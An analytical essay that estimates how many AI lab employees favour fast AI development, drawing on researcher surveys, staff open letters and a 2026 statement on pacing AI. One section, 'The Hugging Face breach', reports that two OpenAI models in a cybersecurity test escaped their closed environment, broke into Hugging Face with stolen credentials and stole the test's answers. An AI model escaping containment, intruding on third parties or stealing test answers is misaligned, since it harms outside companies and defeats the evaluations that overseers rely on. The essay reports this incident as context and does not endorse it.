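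AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024 and has since published new results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Because AI Impacts reuses nearly all its questions, these results are the obvious place to look for an update on pace.

More recent evidence suggests that opinion has moved toward caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If that survey is representative, fewer than half of AI researchers can now want faster frontier development. The result is higher than the 35% recorded in 2023, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier question covered all AI progress and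 did not offer stopping as an answer. A researcher might want medical AI to speed up and the frontier labs to stop.

### From researchers to lab staff

Accelerationist views are probably more common inside the labs than among researchers in general. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has an obvious reason to work elsewhere. Many lab employees also own shares in their company and could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, and people tend to find reasons to believe what benefits them financially.

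In the UCL survey, the 51% who thought AGI was inevitable were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Lab staff probably hold that belief more often than academics do, so they may also be more likely to favor fast development. Academics told Field, Douglas and Krueger that skepticism is part of their culture, while people at frontier companies described huge commercial incentives and first-hand experience of accelerating progress.

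The measured gap between industry and academic researchers is small. In AI Impacts' survey, the median industry researcher put the chance of an extremely good outcome at about 13%, compared with 10% for the median academic. Both gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Other considerations suggest that accelerationists make up a smaller share of lab employees. Some lab employees see dangerous behavior in new models before anyone outside does. Labs also recruit from the AI safety community, whose members mostly told Field that they did not want AGI soon.

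People who have thought more about the risks also tend to rate them higher. AI Impacts' respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Lab staff have presumably thought about it more than most. But Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are already worried.

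Their tables also conflict on this point. In one, 71% of the people who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another, the median for those who had thought more was 5%. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same people, so the evidence linking more thought to more worry is weaker than it first appears.

O'Donovan and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect doubt inside the labs. They argue that the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it, a pattern they call "distance lends enchantment". This may be true of uncertainty, but their own data suggest the opposite for enthusiasm. Only 9% of AI researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate survey.

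A worked example shows how much these considerations could matter. Suppose that a fifth of AI Impacts' respondents worked in industry, a figure invented for illustration. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, so they would make up about 33% of nonrespondents and 31% of everyone invited. Let *k* be how many times as likely an industry researcher is to want "much faster" progress as anyone else, and let *a* be the share of everyone else who want it. The two groups must average out to the published figure:

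0.8*a* + 0.2*ka* = 15.6%.

Solving for *a* at different values of *k* gives the following shares.

| How likely industry researchers are to want "much faster", relative to others (*k*) | Share among others | Share in industry | Share among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 17% | 9% | 15% |
| Equally likely | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Twice as likely | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Three times as likely | 11% | 33% | 18% |

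Adding the missing industry researchers back to the sample barely changes the overall result, which stays between 15% and 18%. The share within industry is far less certain, ranging from 9% to 33%, because it depends almost entirely on *k*. The modest gap in optimism between industry and academia suggests that *k* is not far above one, so 16% to 26% seems reasonable for industry as a whole in 2023.

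Applying that range to frontier labs adds more uncertainty. The labs employ only some of the AI researchers in industry, and they attract both unusually strong believers in AI and people unusually worried about it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and it probably differs between Anthropic and xAI. Researchers who publish at conferences are also a minority of lab staff, so a survey of them is weak evidence about the views of the growing number of people in sales.

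AI Impacts has put its anonymized data online. If the files record each respondent's sector, anyone could reduce this uncertainty by comparing industry and academic researchers' answers about pace. If a fifth of the 646 respondents worked in industry, their roughly 130 answers would be enough to estimate the industry "much faster" share to within six to eight percentage points. A future survey could do better by asking respondents whether they work at a frontier lab.

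## The staff letters of 2023 and 2024

Open letters avoid one weakness of the researcher surveys, because signers normally state where they work. People have interpreted two such letters in opposite ways, but the signatures fall far short of supporting either interpretation. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to quit unless the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reinstated, and some observers took this as a vote for speed over safety. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former lab employees backed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and their support looks like evidence that lab staff want restraint.

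### The letter to OpenAI's board

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and was responsible for holding it to its mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman with almost no warning. By Monday, employees had written to the directors telling them to resign and threatening to follow Altman to a new AI research team at Microsoft.

The list of signers grew quickly. An early report, International Business Times' *OpenAI Employees Threaten To Resign If Sam Altman Isn't Reinstated As CEO*, counted nearly 500 names. On Tuesday morning, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) put the total at about 700, or nearly 90% of the company. The final count is usually given as about 95% of roughly 770 employees, and Altman returned within days.

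The staff letter can be read as support for moving fast, given the reported reasons for Altman's firing. Bloomberg's anonymous sources, cited by Fortune (2023), said Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, disagreed about how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce harm to the public. The dispute reportedly came to a head around OpenAI's first developer conference that month. If the board wanted to slow down, the 95% of staff who wanted the board gone apparently preferred Altman's pace.

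The argument is stronger when it does not depend on the directors' motives. The board was OpenAI's main internal check on its executives. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told Abrams and Williams that the board was designed to keep the company focused on its vision, and that it needed protection from outside pressure. The first time the board used its power against the chief executive, nearly all employees demanded that the directors leave. Few of the signers valued that check enough to stand by it, whatever they thought about the pace of AI development.

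Both versions are hard to sustain because the employees did not know why the board had acted. The directors had given only vague reasons, and even Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, promised to hire an independent investigator to find out what had led to the decision. Employees could therefore hardly have been voting on the board's view of AI progress.

Sutskever's behavior also fits poorly with the interpretation that the dispute was about the speed of AI development. He was supposedly the leading voice for caution, yet he said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Fortune reported that he had signed the letter. It is much more likely that he changed his mind over a weekend about what the firing was doing to the company than about the pace of AI.

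### Other reasons to sign

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the firing had essentially ended that deal. Owning shares generally gives people a reason to like growth, so this explanation overlaps somewhat with the view that employees signed because they wanted faster AI development. But the pending sale gave every employee who held shares a reason to sign that week, whether they wanted AI to speed up or slow down.

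The researchers were less likely to lose their livelihoods. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who joined him, and the signers were already threatening to go to Microsoft. So the financial worry was probably about shares rather than salaries, at least for people with skills that rivals wanted.

Many employees also liked Altman and felt loyal to each other. Altman has said that he personally approves every hire, so most of the staff owed their jobs to him fairly directly. Over the weekend, employees repeatedly posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. The slogan is about colleagues, so a cautious safety researcher could have posted it as sincerely as anyone.

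Peer pressure to sign must have grown as more people signed. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, signed first, so junior employees could see which side senior management was on. Once 700 people had signed, few holdouts were left, and Altman could see who they were if he returned. An AI researcher at the company wrote publicly that everyone was "united", which may have made it harder for doubtful colleagues to refuse. The rise from about 500 signatures to about 700 is consistent with holdouts giving in to the majority, but also with some people having been asleep when the letter first went round.

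Employees also complained in the letter that the directors had given no specific examples to support their allegations and had negotiated in bad faith. They objected to the last-minute appointment of Shear as well, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Shear had replaced Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, within two days. Employees who would have accepted a well-explained decision to slow down might still have refused to work for directors who behaved like this.

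Employees also feared that OpenAI would collapse. In the extract published in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they accused the board of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This might have been true, since a nonprofit devoted to humanity's benefit could in principle conclude that humanity would be better off without its company, but it was unlikely to reassure the staff. The researcher who had described the staff as united also warned that without Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

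Fear of collapse could have led cautious employees in particular to sign. If everyone left for Microsoft, the same people would build much the same models there, outside the control of OpenAI's nonprofit. Someone who worried about AI risk could reasonably have preferred a damaged OpenAI with a new board. Threatening to leave for Microsoft risked causing the outcome they feared, but signing made sense if they expected the threat to work, which it did.

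The signers still asked for oversight. They repeated the leadership team's proposal that the directors resign and appoint "a qualified board" to replace them. This weakens the claim that the staff were rejecting restraint itself, though a board chosen under threat of mass resignation would presumably hesitate to fire Altman again.

### Why near-unanimity reveals so little

Employees could have had all of these motives at once, and the available statements do not show how much each one mattered. This uncertainty hardly affects an estimate of accelerationism, because none of the motives depends much on a person's opinion about the pace of AI. They would have led a very large number of employees to sign whether the company had many accelerationists or few.

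Let *a* be the share of OpenAI's staff who were accelerationists, *s* the fraction of them who signed, and *o* the fraction of everyone else who signed. The total has to come to 95%:

*as* + (1 − *a*)*o* = 0.95.

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (0.95 − *o*)/(*s* − *o*).

The speed reading takes it for granted that accelerationists all signed and that nobody else did. More plausible signing rates lead almost anywhere.

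| Accelerationists who signed (*s*) | Everyone else who signed (*o*) | Implied accelerationist share (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 97% | 90% | 71% |
| 97% | 93% | 50% |
| 97% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | Any share |

Raising the figure in the second column from 93% to 94% lowers the estimated share of accelerationists from half the company to a third. Nobody knows either group's signing rate anywhere near that precisely. If the two groups signed at the same rate, the letter is no evidence of how common accelerationist views are.

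Only about 40 OpenAI employees did not sign the letter, and some of them were probably ill, on leave or unwilling to sign anything. If a fifth of the staff had wanted AI to slow down, the nonsigners could have included at most a quarter of that group, so at least three quarters of it must have signed. That is plausible unless those employees were much less attached to their shares, friends and jobs than their colleagues were.

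The letter shows only that almost nobody at OpenAI was prepared to side openly with directors who had fired a popular chief executive and would not explain why. It would have been much stronger evidence if the board had published its reasons. If the directors had announced that Altman was releasing models too quickly, produced documents to support the charge, and asked the staff to accept a slower schedule, a letter signed by 95% of the company would have been a fairly clear vote about pace.

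### California's SB 1047

The second letter was at least about restraint, since it concerned a bill to regulate AI developers. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as attacks causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 they would also have needed an annual outside audit. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Exactly a year later he signed a different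 law, SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety test results and also protects whistleblowers.

On September 9, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged him to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* put the number at around 120. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed more than 120 in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The signers warned that the most powerful models could soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

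The signers who supported the California bill did not ask for slower progress, so someone who strongly favored speed could have signed. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill while his company xAI was racing to catch up with its rivals, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed. Other signers may have cared mostly about the whistleblower protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, told The Markup (2024) that employees developing advanced AI are in the best position to guard against its dangers. The signatures are therefore evidence only about opposition to binding rules.

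### Signers by company

Thirty-seven of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The remaining 76 or so include people at Anthropic and xAI, and former lab employees. The former employees, who don't count as current staff, include some of the best-known signers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google. Some signers are hard to assign to a lab. Axios described Jan Leike as a former leader of OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, but by then he worked at Anthropic.

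The simple ceiling from the first section, one minus the share of staff who signed, can be calculated for each lab. It assumes that nobody who rejects binding rules would have signed.

| Lab | Current employees who signed | Staff in September 2024 | Ceiling on the accelerationist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | Between 770 and about 1,900 | 98% to 99% |
| Google DeepMind | 19 | No firm figure | Above 95%, unless the lab had fewer than 380 staff |
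| Meta (AI staff) | 3 | No firm figure | Above 95%, unless there were fewer than 60 |
| Anthropic | Fewer than 76 | 650 to 700 | At least 88% |
| xAI | At least 1 | No firm figure | Cannot be calculated |

Anthropic's row includes every signer who did not work at one of the three opposing firms. This deliberately overcounts Anthropic's signers, because the group includes Hinton, Keele and an unknown number of other outsiders. The true ceiling must therefore be higher than 88%.

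These ceilings are so high that they exclude almost nothing. At OpenAI, the ceiling rules out little more than unanimous opposition to binding rules. A useful estimate would again require knowing what share of supporters signed. OpenAI had 1,900 employees and 15 signatures, so if one supporter in ten signed, about 8% of the staff supported the bill. If one in fifty signed, the figure is 39%, and if one in a hundred signed, it is 79%.

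Signers at OpenAI were publicly contradicting their employer about pending legislation, which may help explain why only one in a hundred employees there signed. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds that it would slow innovation. Supporters of the bill who had a mortgage, depended on a visa or hoped for promotion had good reason not to sign. Anonymous signing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the organizers still have to check that each signer works at the lab. Some employees may also have worried about non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer.

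Roughly 730 people at OpenAI signed the reinstatement letter, which their senior managers had signed first. Ten months later, when the company had probably doubled in size, 15 signed a letter that their managers opposed. Employees with a wide range of opinions could have produced both totals if they mostly signed when it was safe to do so, so the two letters together don't show that almost all of OpenAI's staff were accelerationists. Such caution probably explains a good deal of the difference between the totals, but the letters asked for such different things that nobody can say how much.

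### Supporting safety but not this bill

Many people who did not sign would have had no objection to safety rules in general. Some disliked the bill's drafting. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that "reasonable care" would force companies to guess what a court might later find reasonable. He thought the safest legal strategy would be to copy every other company, and anyone who tried a new safety method would risk being sued for it. The whole industry would end up with the same safety practices and blind spots.

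This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on how much the bill would have changed. Supporters replied that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care. If so, developers already had an incentive to copy their competitors, and the bill would have added written plans and audits that might reveal when they were all making the same mistake. An employee could still have found Chilson's argument convincing and refused to sign out of concern for safety.

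Even supporters of the bill could be lukewarm. Anthropic came to favor it only after it was amended, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. An Anthropic employee who fully agreed with him might well have wanted Newsom to sign the bill but felt no urge to campaign for it.

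Other people preferred a national law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued for federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws", Digital Trends reported. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the company was arguing in good faith. They replied that Congress had shown no willingness to act, and that if it did, a federal law could override California's. That seems right, since a state law in 2024 would not have stopped Congress from passing a better one in 2025. But employees can sincerely believe a weak argument, especially one they hear at work, and those who believed this one did not necessarily oppose binding rules.

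In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress also argued that restricting openly released models in California would not stop people in other states from releasing versions of them online. The argument had some merit for hobbyists and small groups who modify models, but less for large developers, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and few large developers could afford to give up that market.

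Concern about open models may have mattered most at Meta, which at the time let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. An engineer there could fear that legal liability would end this practice, and regard open release as good for both science and safety. This engineer is hard to place in the accelerationism debate. She opposes a particular binding rule, and perhaps any rule with the same effect on open models, but she might readily accept audits for models that stay inside a company.

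### The request for a veto

People who wanted Newsom to veto the bill had their own *Open Letter*, which had 228 entries in mid-September 2024, although at least four people appear twice. If many lab employees were eager to fight regulation, they could easily have signed it, and those at OpenAI, Google and Meta would have been agreeing with their employers.

Only five entries list a frontier lab or its parent company: three list Meta, one lists Google and one lists OpenAI. The OpenAI signer was Lukasz Kaiser, a well-known researcher. No entry lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University, so including him would bring the count to six.

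The number was small even though the letter reached accelerationists. Its signers included Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who signed as head of his company Extropic, and several people at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. Most of the other signers were startup founders, academics, investors and policy advocates. The letter evidently circulated among such people, and many lab employees may never have seen it.

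Not all the signers can be counted as accelerationists. They endorsed a text describing them as "all for thoughtful regulation of AI" that is based on evidence and makes the technology safer. One signer was a director of AI model alignment at the chipmaker NVIDIA. An engineer at Together AI commented that he was "not dogmatic on these issues" but thought the bill premature, because the right safety standards probably differ between applications. A manager at another company called AI "overblown marketing" and doubted that anything like real machine intelligence would arrive within a century. He opposed the bill because he expected little from AI, which is nearly the opposite of Verdon's position. None of the five signers who listed a lab or its parent company left a substantive comment, so their reasons are unknown.

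It is tempting to compare the two sides directly. At the three companies that opposed the bill, 37 employees signed in favor and five signed against, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio among all employees, though, depends on how readily each side signed:

supporters/opponents = (37/5) × (opponents' signing rate/supporters' signing rate).

If supporters were 7.4 times as likely to sign as opponents, the two sides were equally large. A difference of that size is quite possible, because the organizers of the letter in favor specifically sought lab employees, whereas the request for a veto was open to anyone. Opponents at these companies also had less need to sign, since their employers' lobbyists were already making the case to Newsom. But only supporters took a professional risk by signing, which should have made the difference smaller.

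At Meta alone, the signatures split three to three, or three to four counting LeCun. This is consistent with the company's commitment to open models, but it is weak evidence because one more signature on either side would change the balance.

Five signatures make it somewhat less likely that many lab employees were angry enough about regulation to campaign against it, but they are hardly any evidence against a large group who disliked the bill and didn't campaign. If a fifth of OpenAI's 1,900 employees, or 380 people, had opposed the bill, all but one of them could plausibly have ignored a letter written mainly by and for people outside the company.

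## The 2026 statement on pacing AI development

More than a thousand AI lab employees took a position on whether the world should be able to slow AI down in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026. It appears to be the largest statement lab staff have made about the speed of AI. Its subject is closer to accelerationism than that of SB 1047, which dealt with safety plans and audits. Few lab employees had taken a public side on that bill nearly two years earlier.

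### What the signers requested

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need a way to buy time, it argues, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers ask only for American support for international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

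The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and it proposes no speed limit, treaty terms or threshold at which pacing should begin. Its request concerns only AI that builds AI, so a signer could still want new medicines and better chatbots as soon as possible.

Some news coverage missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, opens with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Counting the signers as opponents of the present pace is the same mistake.

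The statement's mild wording attracted signatures. Zvi, who endorsed it, thought the drafters had been clever to separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and to write "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". He thought far fewer people would have signed if it had said "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers could take it to mean security lapses and signers could take it to mean the end of humanity. Zvi agreed and thought the drafters had made it ambiguous on purpose.

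The statement's vague wording is good campaigning, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret, since people with quite different opinions can sign it. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity" was needed about what pacing would mean.

### How the organizers gathered signatures

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the statement, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Two former OpenAI employees, the safety researcher Steven Adler and the policy adviser Page Hedley, co-founded Guidelight. The list had more than a thousand names on its first day, so the organizers must have approached many employees privately beforehand. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, noted that Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating. Zvi had the impression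 that the organizers focused mainly on senior people. Some junior employees may never have been invited, in which case their missing signatures would not show what they think.

The organizers do not appear to have published how they checked signers' identities. They listed an employer even for anonymous signers, so they must at least have asked for one. They also knew roon's real name, although they printed his pseudonym. The list includes a few people who are not lab staff, such as a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, but they hardly affect the totals.

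### The Hugging Face breach

The statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed an accident during an internal cybersecurity test. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research system, used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their closed environment and onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

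An accident like this could easily have made employees more willing to sign, so the totals may reflect unusual anxiety that month. Notebookcheck treats the breach as the trigger for the statement, but its evidence is thin. It relies partly on a comment it credits to Ilya Sutskever, by then head of the company Safe Superintelligence. Dawn Song of Meta actually wrote that comment, and she does not mention the breach.

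Of the 70 signers whose comments appear in akrolsmir's copy of the list, only one, a data engineer at Meta, mentions Hugging Face. The breach may still have prompted people who already agreed with the statement to sign it, which would have raised the signing rate without changing anyone's opinion.

### Who signed

On July 28 the list had 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller or less central companies, such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Mistral.

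The list's growth soon slowed from about 80 names a day to about ten. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names on July 30, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 1,324 on August 2, apparently the latest exact figure. Given the slowdown, the final total is probably not much higher.

Safety researchers were prominent among the signers, but many people in other jobs signed too. They included Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Anthropic's base models, and Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product, Claude Code. Several people who train OpenAI's base models also signed, as did recruiters and account executives. A person's job is therefore a poor guide to whether they would sign, and some of the people contributing most to AI progress want someone to be able to slow it.

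About a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with about a fifth at other companies. Google's employees may have felt more exposed because Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had not endorsed the statement. But Meta had not endorsed it either, and most of its signers gave their names.

Nobody on the July 28 list, named or anonymous, gave xAI or its parent company SpaceX as an employer. Zvi called this the one conspicuous absence. It fits xAI's reputation for wanting to move fast, but Guidelight may also have been poorly placed to collect signatures there. According to an article on Encode AI's site, it had co-written a letter before SpaceX's planned share sale warning investors about xAI's poor safety record. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had also endorsed a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for an international body to set standards for new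 models, ABC11 reported. With no signatures from xAI, the statement doesn't lower the ceiling on the accelerationist share there, which remains 100%.

### Each lab's share and ceiling

Andrew Trask estimated the share of each lab's employees who signed the statement by dividing the number of signers by the number of people who list the lab as their employer on LinkedIn. His estimates, which Zvi reproduces, were 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

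LinkedIn probably overstates these headcounts. It listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in July, but the company reported about 5,300 in a filing two months later, after hiring rapidly. The interpolated figure of 4,500 is safer. Trask's figure for Google DeepMind is also flawed because he divided the number of signers from all of Google, including one in Google Cloud's media and entertainment business, by the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

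The table below uses the July 28 signatures, a staff count of 4,500 for Anthropic, and the LinkedIn staff counts for the other two labs. The last three columns give the largest possible share of staff who oppose any coordinated ability to slow AI. The 100% column is the simple ceiling.

| Lab | Signers | Staff | Ceiling at a 100% signing rate | At 30% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About 4,500 | 88% | 61% | 21% |
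| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| Google DeepMind | 191, from all of Google | 10,219 | 98% | 94% | 88% |

Better headcounts would not change the simple ceilings much. If LinkedIn overstates OpenAI's staff as much as it does Anthropic's, OpenAI had about 8,500 employees and its simple ceiling falls from 97% to 96%. Later signatures also make little difference, since Anthropic's simple ceiling would still be 84% even if all 190 people who signed between July 28 and August 2 worked there. There is no usable count of Meta's AI staff, but its simple ceiling is above 95% unless the company had fewer than 1,240 AI staff.

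Anthropic's employees were nearly four times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. If supporters at both companies signed at the same rate, support for pacing was far more common at Anthropic, but that assumption is doubtful. Support could have been equally common at both if Anthropic's supporters were nearly four times as willing to sign, or nearly four times as likely to be invited. For a majority of OpenAI's staff to have agreed with the statement, no more than about one supporter in sixteen can have signed, which is low but possible.

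### Signatures from the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Zvi's list of prominent OpenAI signers does not include Sam Altman, but Altman said on a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Their support made it safe for employees to sign, and perhaps good for their careers.

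Anthropic's 533 signatures probably still understate support for the statement, since many supporters likely did not bother to sign. But when a chief executive signs, more of the people who agree will sign too, so each signature represents fewer silent supporters. If 15% of Anthropic's supporters signed, 79% of the company agreed with the statement. If Amodei's example raised the signing rate to 50%, only 24% agreed. Some employees may also have signed to please him without holding any opinion, which would lower the true figure further.

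The evidence limits how strong this pull can have been. About 88% of Anthropic's employees had not signed by the end of the first day, although their chief executive had. By contrast, when OpenAI's senior managers signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, about 95% of the company joined them. According to Notebookcheck, both companies officially endorsed the statement only after it went online, so many of the early signers probably signed before their employer had taken a public position.

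The leaders might have had commercial motives. Critics of such statements often suspect that companies want rules that keep out competitors, or want to advertise how powerful their models are. O'Callahan (2026), a senior engineer at Google who signed because he agreed with the text, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He believes that everyone he knows on the list was sincere. His account is first-hand, although the people he knows are not a random sample of signers.

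Pachocki's later behavior also suggests that he meant it. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. This was an awkward time for OpenAI's chief scientist to say so, because the company had just released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date.

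### What a signature rules out

A person who believes that nobody should ever be able to slow AI down could not honestly sign the statement. Each sincere signature is therefore evidence that the signer does not hold one half of the position against restraint, the rejection of a coordinated ability to slow AI.

The statement is weaker evidence about the other half of accelerationism, the rejection of binding safety rules. The "tools" could be voluntary agreements between companies or ways to verify that a rival has slowed down, so an employee who disliked nearly every proposed AI law could still have signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture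 and distrusts what governments might do with powerful AI.

Signing is even weaker evidence that someone doesn't want faster development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". His comment doesn't show whether they are happy with the present pace or want a faster one.

Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a post that Zvi reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". A slowdown could still leave AI advancing faster than it does today because the signers expect automated research to speed up AI development. Suppose AI would advance ten times as fast as it does now if nobody intervened, and a researcher thinks society could handle at most three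 times today's pace. That researcher would support pacing and still want AI to advance three times as fast as it does today. Ball may well hold this kind of view. If so, on the definitions used here, he has a speed preference but rejects opposition to restraint.

Some signers share part of their audience with accelerationists. The roon account is the best-known example. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, announced the decision to sign with an apology of sorts to "my accelerationist followers". The employee promised to fight against a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell" of endless approvals, and looked forward to humans living among many artificial superintelligences, but concluded that coordination was still worth having to reduce the risk of disaster.

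The signers should not all be counted as supporters of slightly slower acceleration. Ball and Wildeford were describing people they had spoken to, and both had reason to reassure readers who feared that the labs wanted to stop. O'Callahan calls the demand to step on the accelerator and win the AI race "nonsense", and asks what the finish line is. That is a good question, though an accelerationist could answer that the benefits of AI arrive along the way and do not depend on anyone finishing first.

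### The reasons signers gave

The 70 comments on the July 28 list show how much signers of the same statement can disagree. About 20 signers made some form of the most common complaint, that competition forces companies or countries to hurry. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition made every lab do as little as possible about catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders privately fear them. This is a reason to want coordination regardless of how fast one thinks AI should ideally advance.

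Only about seven commenters clearly wanted AI to slow down now or soon, though another reader might count a few more or fewer. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's base models, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, although a slower pace would at least delay whatever medical benefits AI brings.

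Slightly more of the commenters had reservations about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not yet think the current pace was dangerous. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while rivals advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands.

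Accelerationists make several of these objections too, but Sawyer and the others concluded that somebody should prepare the tools anyway.

Signers also differed widely about how dangerous AI is. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but considered the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. In a post that Zvi reproduced, Drake Thomas of Anthropic gave a very rough 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. An anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the security capabilities of frontier models, and was worried about attacks on hospitals.

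No commenter asked for AI to advance faster than it does now. This is mildly informative, but people who comment on a statement about slowing AI are unlikely to ask for faster progress. The commenters were also only 6% of signers and probably held stronger opinions than the rest.

### Other staff statements

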